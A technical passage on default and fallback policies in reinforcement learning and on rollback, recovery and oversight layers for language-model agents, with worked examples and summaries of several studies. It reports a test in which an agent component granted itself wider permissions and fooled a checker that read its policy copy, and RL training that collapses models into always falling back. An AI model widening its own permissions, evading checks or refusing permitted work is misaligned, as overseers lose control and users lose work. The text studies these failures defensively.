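All these defaults assume that doing nothing is harmless. Krakovna and colleagues give the counterexample of a car on a winding road. Doing nothing leads to a crash, so an agent measured against that default incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car.

Suppose the car drives at 20 m/s through a bend with a radius of 200 m, and "do nothing" means no steering. After going straight for $x$ metres, it is about $x^2/(2 \cdot 200)$ metres from the middle of its lane. A 1.8 m wide car in a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m to spare on each side. After half a second the car has drifted 0.25 m and is still in its lane, after one second it has drifted 1 m and crossed the line, and after three seconds it is about 9 m off course. Comparing an action with "do nothing" over one step would miss the danger, and comparing it with a rollout of "do nothing" would make a crash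 the baseline for judging every action.

Suppose the attainable value is 10 if the car is on the road, 9 if the coffee has spilled, and 0 if the car is wrecked. The table shows the penalty under each default policy.

| What the car does | No steering, all changes count | No steering, only losses count | Lane keeping, all changes count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives carefully | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Drives and spills the coffee | 9 | 0 | 1 |
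| Leaves the road | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With "no steering" as the default, the penalty either favours crashing or doesn't distinguish between the three outcomes. Lane keeping as the default ranks them sensibly. Lane keeping has to respond to the road, so it needs a policy with feedback and can't be a macro-action. It also needs an initiation set, because it works only where the car can see the lane and is slow enough for the bend, and a termination condition for where the markings stop. Beyond that point the designer has to supply another default. Krakovna and colleagues note that a default such as following the road is hard to define independently of the task.

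A penalty for deviating from the default policy does not discourage harm that the default also causes. If the default is too passive, the penalty discourages ordinary behaviour. For a self-driving car, braking to a halt is a good fallback option, but as the default it would make all normal driving count as a deviation. The option that keeps an agent safe in an emergency is often different from the option that represents what would normally happen.

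The choice matters even more when the agent also retreats to the default. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the auxiliary returns with arbitrary scores from several evaluators, such as smaller AI models, and let the designer pick a default action for each state. The agent maximises its own score minus $\lambda_t$ times the total difference between the evaluators' scores for its action and for the default. After every step the weight changes:

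$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the observed harm, from 0 to 1, $\alpha$ is the target rate of harm and $\eta$ is a step size. With $\alpha = 0.05$, one step with a harm of 1 raises the weight as much as 19 harmless steps lower it. Overman and Bayati prove that the agent always takes the default action above some weight, and that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below the target even if an adversary chooses the situations.

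The second proof assumes that enough caution eventually makes the agent safe. A default of "no steering" violates this assumption in the bend, because each time the car leaves its lane, the penalty weight rises and ties the car more closely to the default that took it out. The default can differ from state to state, so a designer could use lane keeping instead, but the penalty would still be computed for one action at a time.

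### The old policy as the default

If a company already has a working policy, that policy is a natural default. The aim is then to achieve at least the same return, and returns are easier to compare than states of the world.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, consider an agent that learns from a fixed set of recorded data and can't try anything out. Their rule is to copy the old policy $\pi_b$ wherever the data are scarce:

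$$\pi(a \mid s) = \pi_b(a \mid s) \quad \text{if the data contain fewer than } N_\wedge \text{ examples of } a \text{ in } s$$

The remaining probability goes to whichever well-tested action looks best. Suppose the old policy turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30%, goes straight 15% and reverses 5%, and the data contain only a few examples of the last two. The new policy still goes straight 15% of the time and reverses 5%, however good or bad those actions look, and puts the other 80% on whichever turn looks better. A variant treats the old probabilities of the rarely tried actions as upper limits, so the agent can drop one that looks bad but can't use either more often than before.

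The first rule has a guarantee. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the new policy's return falls short of the old one's by at most

$$\zeta = \frac{4V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2}{N_\wedge}\log\frac{2|S||A|\,2^{|S|}}{\delta}} - \Delta$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return and $\Delta$ is the improvement that the data predict. For a grid with 25 states, four actions, $\gamma = 0.95$, a maximum return of 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the first term is about 128 when $N_\wedge = 20$. To bring it down to 0.1, the data would need about 33 million examples of each action in each state. The theorem shows what the safety depends on but certifies nothing at realistic amounts of data.

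The experiments are more encouraging. On such a grid, Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 data sets with an old policy that scored 0.4 (the best possible score was 0.6). Ordinary learning from the data improved on the old policy on average but sometimes produced disastrous policies, because it relied on actions that appeared only once or twice in the data. The variant stayed above the old policy even in the worst 1% of runs. The first rule was slightly worse, and fell below the old policy only with a low $N_\wedge$ and very little data. In a simulated helicopter task, an ordinary deep network did worse than the old policy on average. The network that used the rule did better, and with $N_\wedge$ of at least 8 it also did better in the worst 10% of runs. The variant usually performed better than the first rule, but it has no guarantee. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*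 (2019) reports that a softened version of the rule improves both safety and average performance.

Conservative exploration applies the idea to an agent that learns by acting. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require that after every episode $k$

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} V^{\pi_j} \ge (1-\alpha)\,k\,V^{\pi_b}$$

where $V^{\pi_j}$ is the expected return of the policy used in episode $j$. Before trying a new policy, the agent estimates its return pessimistically, and it runs the old policy instead if the inequality might fail. If the old policy earns 10 per episode and $\alpha = 0.1$, nine episodes of it build up enough credit for one episode that might earn nothing.

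They prove that, with high probability, the agent never breaks the rule and its total loss from learning grows at the same rate as without the rule. In a simulated stock-keeping problem with a horizon of 70,000 steps, they checked the rule over the first 15,000. The agent never broke it in that period, whereas an unconstrained learner did so for a significant share of the time. *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that needs no model of the environment because it reweights earlier runs to estimate a new policy's return. The agent never broke the rule in a small grid or in a task where a car must climb a hill, though for the car they set $\alpha$ to 0.5 and limited the theoretical safety margin by hand. Versions with deep networks were safe most of the time.

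Going back to the old policy doesn't always restore the credit. If an experiment has emptied the warehouse, the old policy will earn less than it would have without the experiment. Garcelon and colleagues' analysis for problems without fixed episodes assumes that every policy eventually gets from any state to any other, so it doesn't cover a robot that falls down a stairwell and can't get back up. The rule also allows one terrible episode after nine good ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) therefore requires the expected return to stay close to the old policy's in every episode, so the agent can't use credit from good episodes to offset a bad one.

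None of these papers extends its rule to options. Garcelon and colleagues come closest, because their setting has no fixed episodes and the agent runs each policy for a stretch of unknown length. They let each stretch be at most one step longer than the previous one, and before it starts they check whether the agent would still satisfy the rule in the worst case over that length.

Safe policy improvement extends easily to options if every option lasts the same number of steps, $k$. The agent's decisions then form an ordinary MDP with a discount of $\gamma^k$, and the theorem applies using counts of how often each option appears in each state in the data. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and options of 20 steps, $1/(1-\gamma^k)$ is about 1.6 instead of 20, so the agent needs about 1/165 as many examples of each choice for the same first term. Each example takes 20 steps to collect, so the agent needs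 about one-eighth as many steps of data. The old policy must have used those options, though, or the data will contain no examples of them.

In conservative exploration, an agent must follow the old policy for longer before it can try a longer untested option. If the option might earn nothing for 20 steps and $\alpha = 0.1$, the agent must first collect reward from 180 steps of the old policy. If it can safely interrupt the option after five steps, it needs only 45 such steps.

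## Fallback behaviour in language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as editing files, running commands or calling online services. Stopping is easier for such an agent than for a car, because a file stays as it is when nobody touches it. But some half-finished states are unsafe to leave. For example, an agent that has debited one account but not yet credited the other has to finish the transfer or undo it.

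The usual fallbacks take several steps, and each fits the description of an option:

| Fallback | Where it can start | When it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | The agent hasn't changed anything yet | The user knows that the agent has no answer |
| Stop and report | The present state can safely stay as it is | Nothing the agent started is still running, and the user has the report |
| Hand over | The present state is safe until someone with the right permissions can take over | The recipient has accepted the task |
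| Roll back | A valid earlier state exists, and the agent can still undo every change since | A check confirms that the system matches the earlier state |

A message that the restore command has run doesn't show that a rollback is complete, because the command may have failed. A hand-over to a person needs a time limit in case nobody answers, and a second fallback for when the limit expires.

Few researchers in this area use the vocabulary of options. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives each skill an applicability condition and a termination condition, and compares them with an option's initiation set and $\beta$. *From Task Allocation to Risk Clearing* (2026) defines the skills of robots, people and software as options in Sutton and colleagues' sense. Both papers concern skills in general. Work on undoing actions mostly borrows from database theory, where a "saga" is a long transaction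 split into steps, each with another step that compensates for it if the transaction fails.

### When an agent can still undo its actions

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates the agent's own state, such as its context and beliefs, from the state of the world. Reloading a saved conversation restores only the agent's state. An agent reloaded to a point before it sent an email has no record of the email, but the recipient still has it, and the agent may send another. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that restoring the world requires an inverse for every operation since the saved state. A single operation without an inverse therefore prevents a full rollback.

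*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for restoring a state exactly. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the agent must have permission to write it back without help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the changed state. These conditions define the initiation set of an exact rollback. Waghmare and Sufi also sort 536 tools into five classes, from "no effect" to "irreversible", and label 115 irreversible. These labels are uncertain because Sufi's AI-assisted review matched them for only 75 of 148 tools.

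Experiments show that an exact rollback can still do damage. In one test on four text files, an agent edited each file and a colleague then edited a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copies erased the colleague's work in all four files. A three-way merge, which compares the saved copy with both later versions, removed only the agent's edit. When both edits affected the same line, the merge left the file unchanged. In another test, a database tool committed each update immediately, so a later ROLLBACK command had no open transaction to cancel. Writing the old value back worked, provided the command first checked that nobody had changed the row since.

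When an agent can't restore the earlier state exactly, it may be able to compensate. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system called SagaLLM, which prepares a compensating action for each step in advance and runs these actions in reverse order after a failure. Compensation can leave some effects in place. For example, refunding a charge doesn't cancel an overdraft fee it caused. *Task-State Governance* (2026) therefore proposes showing users, before a rollback, which effects the system can't undo. Few agents can do any of this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, calls rollback the rarest capability it examined and finds that undoing external effects is rarer still.

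### Training a model to fall back

A fallback helps only if the agent uses it. Reinforcement learning for language models usually rewards only success, so a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward than admitting failure. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose GracefulRL, which gives a reward of 1 for success, $c$ for falling back and 0 for an error, with $c$ between 0 and 1. They call the safe behaviour a "fallback policy" and don't refer to the options framework.

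An attempt that succeeds with probability $q$ has an average reward of $q$, so the agent should try only if $q$ is above $c$. If success gains $G$ and an error loses $L$, both relative to falling back, $c$ should be $L/(G+L)$. For example, $c = 0.8$ suits a task in which an error is four times as bad as a success is good.

**Collapse to permanent fallback.** Let $p_S$, $p_F$ and $p_E$ be the probabilities of success, fallback and error. The ordinary objective is the expected reward, $J = p_S + c\,p_F$. Suppose early in training the model solves 20% of the problems it tries and $c = 0.4$. Falling back then earns twice as much on average as trying, so the model learns to fall back on almost everything. It stops practising, so it never becomes good enough for trying to earn more than falling back.

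The gradient then becomes too small to move the model away from the fallback. In the simplest case, the model gives each of the three outcomes a score, and a higher score means a higher probability. The slope of the expected reward $J$ with respect to the success score is $p_S(1-J)$, where $p_S$ is the probability of success. If the model falls back 99% of the time and succeeds 1% of the time, this slope is only about 0.006. Arora and colleagues prove that, as one outcome approaches certainty, the gradient shrinks at least in proportion to the probability left for the other outcomes.

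**The replacement objective.** GracefulRL maximises

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

The logarithm makes a rare success count for much more. In the same example, the slope with respect to the success score is 0.594, a hundred times larger. Arora and colleagues prove that the gradient doesn't vanish as the model approaches permanent fallback or permanent error, as long as some change in its parameters can still make a better outcome more likely. The proof covers the exact gradient, but training estimates it from a limited number of attempts.

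The new objective also has a different optimum. Suppose the model solves a problem with probability $q$ whenever it tries, and $q$ is below $c$. Expected reward is highest if the model never tries, but the new objective is highest if it tries with probability $(1-c)/(1-q)$. With $c = 0.8$ and $q = 0.2$, it tries a quarter of the time and is wrong 20% of the time. These attempts keep the model practising, but not trying would be safer. At the exact optimum, the error rate on any problem is at most $1-c$, but training may not reach the optimum, and the limit may not hold on new problems.

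In the first test, a small neural network in a maze had to reach a goal within 50 steps or walk to a safe square. A clear passage always connected the start to the safe square. Hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. With $c = 0.4$, two standard policy-gradient methods, GRPO and RLOO, learned within a few updates to go to the safe square every time. RLOO did the same at 0.3 and at every higher value. At 0.2 it kept some success but soon stopped improving, and at 0.1 it almost stopped using the fallback. GracefulRL had more successes and fewer errors than two stronger baselines, one of which continually adjusted $c$ in proportion to the current success rate.

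Arora and colleagues then trained language models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on mathematics problems. A sentence after each problem specified the level of caution, from always attempting an answer ($c = 0$) to avoiding guesses ($c = 0.8$). On AIME, a competition for American school students, the larger model's error rate fell from 79.1% at the lowest level to 8.9% at the highest, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

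At $c = 0$, 79.1% of the model's answers were wrong, so it solved at most 20.9% of the problems at that setting and 17.8% at $c = 0.8$. It therefore abstained on at least 73% of the problems at $c = 0.8$, and at most two thirds of the answers it gave there were right. A model that answered only when it had an 80% chance of success would be right more often.

The fallback in this test is a single answer, "I don't know". It has no later steps that could fail and leaves nothing to undo, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn when a rollback will work.

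The last test was Minesweeper, which involves a sequence of irreversible moves. Uncovering a mine counted as an error, clearing the board as a success, and reaching the end without doing either as a fallback. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters on puzzles that took eight turns and tested it on 500 puzzles with a limit of twelve turns.

| Training | $c$ | Success | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
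| No reward for fallback | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 0% |

At $c = 0.5$, the model made fewer errors and solved more puzzles. Arora and colleagues suggest that cautious play leads to boards that are easier to finish. The model without a fallback reward made many of its errors late in the game, when it could win only by gambling. The model trained with RLOO again learned only to fall back.

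GracefulRL makes errors rarer but doesn't rule them out, and the most cautious Minesweeper model still hit a mine in 5.6% of games. Arora and colleagues didn't test coding agents or long tasks, where a fallback can also go wrong. Agents in those settings would also need a check on the fallback that doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

### When an agent may resume saved work

An agent that fails partway through a long task can often restart from a saved state, but the latest one isn't always suitable. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a document with an approved version A and a later version B that failed a required check. If a tool call then fails, the agent should resume from A. The paper defines recoverability as a system's ability to choose a supported saved state and a permitted next action, or to stop the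 agent from continuing automatically.

In their terms, the chosen state is a "continuation source" and the action a "recovery route". In the language of options, these conditions define the initiation set of a resume option and can change after the agent saves the state. For example, an approval may expire, ruling out the state. A state can also remain valid when no action from it is permitted, for instance because an earlier request might still take effect and a retry would duplicate it.

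Zhang and Liu compared two rules for choosing which saved version to restore, using 20 pairs of runs. In each pair, a language model had written a version B that broke a requirement, such as keeping a certain heading, and a formatting tool then timed out. A rule that restored the latest saved version always chose B, while their rule always chose an earlier version, A. A model then repaired the restored file, and all 40 final files passed the check, so the check alone would not have revealed that half of the runs resumed from a rejected version. The repair may also miss damage in B that the check doesn't cover.

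In a separate test with scripted tasks that failed at step 2, 4 or 8, restarting from the beginning took 2, 4 or 8 extra actions, while restoring a saved state took one.

Another test covered the decision to withhold, using 18 cases in six groups of three. In each group, the agent had to continue in one case, the evidence for every saved state had expired in another, and an unresolved external effect ruled out every action in the third. The program made the right decision in all 36 runs, whereas always refusing would have been right in only 24. The experimenters supplied the rules and the evidence, so the result shows that the program follows rules but not that it can judge evidence in an unfamiliar situation.

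The component that requests actions was also replaced with one that gave itself wider permissions. The unauthorised action went through in both versions of the test. A checker that took its copy of the policy from that component accepted the run, while a checker that used a copy made beforehand rejected it. An agent's safety layer therefore has to keep its rules where the agent can't change them. It also has to check each action against those rules before the action runs, because the second checker detected the violation only afterwards.

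### When the outcome of a tool call is unknown

When an agent asks a payment service to charge a customer and the request times out, either the charge went through and the confirmation was lost, or the charge never happened. If the agent can't tell which and the service doesn't recognise duplicate requests, retrying could charge the customer twice and not retrying could leave the task unfinished. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang et al., 2026) proves that in such cases no rule, even a randomised one, can avoid duplicates, always complete the task eventually and never falsely claim completion. A safe agent therefore sometimes has to stop or hand the task over without completing it.

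*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies how an agent should recover from such timeouts. Its controller lists every state of the outside services that fits what the agent has observed. The controller can query a service, wait, resend a request, compensate or hand over, but a shared check blocks any action that would add a violation in even one listed state, however unlikely. This check is much like the strict rule for the recoverable set, which also considers every possible next state.

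A retry passes the check if, for example, the service can match it to the first request by an identifier that hasn't expired. A query that finds no charge isn't enough on its own, because the first request may still be on its way. Compensation can also time out, leaving the agent with a second unknown outcome. The controller marks a task complete only if the goal holds in every listed state and no pending effect could undo it.

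A planner that looked several steps ahead completed 28 of 37 synthetic cases, as did three simpler strategies with the same check. Stopping at once completed only 2. The planner took about 9.5 seconds of computing time in total, against 0.14 seconds for fixed rules. Much of the benefit therefore came from having several recovery actions and a reliable check, and looking further ahead added little.

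A second experiment let two language models choose the actions. In 58 paired runs, they completed 30 tasks when they saw the planner's recommendation and 9 when they saw only the evidence. The check rejected 123 of their 272 proposals as unsafe when they had the recommendation, and 317 of 399 when they did not. So the models relied heavily on the check even when they had good advice.

Zhu and colleagues give the controller a complete list of how each service might behave, including the possible results of later attempts. Real services rarely publish such a list, and the guarantee fails if the list omits what actually happens. Zhu and colleagues also say a hand-over should include the requests already made, their known effects, the outcomes still in doubt, the remaining work, the permitted next actions and the resources used. Nobody received the hand-overs in the experiments, so the experiments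 don't show whether a person could finish the task from one.

### Enforcing a recovery policy

ADF-EA, the system Li and colleagues built, places a layer of checks between a language-model agent and the devices it controls. A contract for each device action states when the agent may call it, what it should achieve, what evidence shows that it worked, and what recovery is permitted. For an agent putting an object into a cabinet, the rules distinguish four situations:

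- The cabinet failed to open, and a sensor confirms it. The agent may retry if the contract permits it and it has retries left.
- The cabinet opened but has since closed. The agent may open it again, and this doesn't count as a retry.
- The agent placed the object but has no evidence that this worked. It may look again or stop, but not repeat the action.
- The cabinet is already open. The layer rejects another request to open it.

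The layer keeps its record of unresolved actions and remaining retries when the agent revises its plan, so that the agent can't get more retries by rewriting the plan. Li and colleagues prove that every permitted retry or repair follows these rules, assuming the contracts and the evidence are correct.

An experiment compared the system with two published methods and with an agent that had no checks, in 17 simulated conditions with missing evidence, faults or misleading responses. The agent could complete the task in 14 of these and had to stop in the other three.

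| Method | Completed with valid evidence | Calls that broke a rule | Stopped correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADF-EA | 14 of 14 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
| ToolGate | 9 of 14 | 10 | 2 of 3 |
| Verified Tool Calls | 12 of 14 | 14 | 0 of 3 |
| No checks | 11 of 14 | 14 | 0 of 3 |

Verified Tool Calls achieved the physical goal in all 14 conditions, but sometimes broke rules to do so. Li and colleagues designed the conditions and wrote their own versions of the two published methods, so the table is better evidence that the mechanism works as intended than of how the methods would compare elsewhere.

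The rules can also keep an agent from finishing a task. In three runs in a simulated household, the agent put an object into a container, but the experimenters withheld the evidence that it had succeeded. The layer blocked every attempt to repeat the action, and the agent stopped with the container still open, one step short of finishing the task.

### Migrating a database

Consider an agent that has to change how an online shop stores addresses. The old column holds each address as one line of text, and the new columns will hold the street, city and postcode separately. The agent works in four steps:

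1. Save a copy of the table.
2. Add the new columns, fill them from the old text and commit the change. From then on, a small program copies every change in one version to the other.
3. Switch the shop's software to the new columns.
4. Delete the old column.

The available rollback changes along the way:

| Stage | Rollback | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| During step 2, before the commit | Cancel the transaction | Nothing |
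| After step 2 | Delete the new columns | Nothing |
| After step 3 | Switch the software back, then delete the new columns | Nothing in the table |
| After step 4 | Restore the saved copy | Every change since step 1 |

If customers change 200 addresses a day and the agent deletes the old column a week after saving the copy, restoring the copy loses 1,400 changes. So the agent has no acceptable rollback after step 4. It could try to merge the saved copy with the later changes, but that is a new repair task with its own risks.

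Until step 4, the agent is safe because it can go back. Afterwards, it is safe only if the new table can stay as it is. In the terms used for the car, the deletion has to lead straight into the terminal safe set, because no fallback remains that could bring the agent there later. A check before step 4 therefore has to establish several things:

- The new columns contain everything the old one did. The agent can join the three parts again and compare the result with the old text. If 300 of 100,000 addresses don't match, the old column may be the only correct record of them.
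- No program still reads the old column. A billing program that runs once a month could easily escape a one-day test.
- No earlier step has an unknown outcome. If the command in step 2 timed out, it may still be running.
- The permission to delete still applies to the table as it is now.
- The saved copy works. The agent can test this by restoring it to a separate database.

The first of these checks should also come before step 3. Once the software uses the new columns, the shop prints its parcel labels from them, and a rollback can't recover a parcel already sent to the wrong address.

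If any check fails, the agent should stop, leave both versions in place and report the problem. This requires only some storage and upkeep of the copying program. Suppose correctly deleting the old column gains 1 point and a wrong deletion loses 999. Then $c = 0.999$, and the agent should delete only if it is more than 99.9% sure. None of the models that Arora and colleagues trained was nearly that reliable, so a separate program should run the checks and block the delete command until they all pass.

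If the reply to the delete command gets lost, the agent can query the database to check whether the column still exists. Repeating the command is harmless unless someone has since created a new column with the same name.
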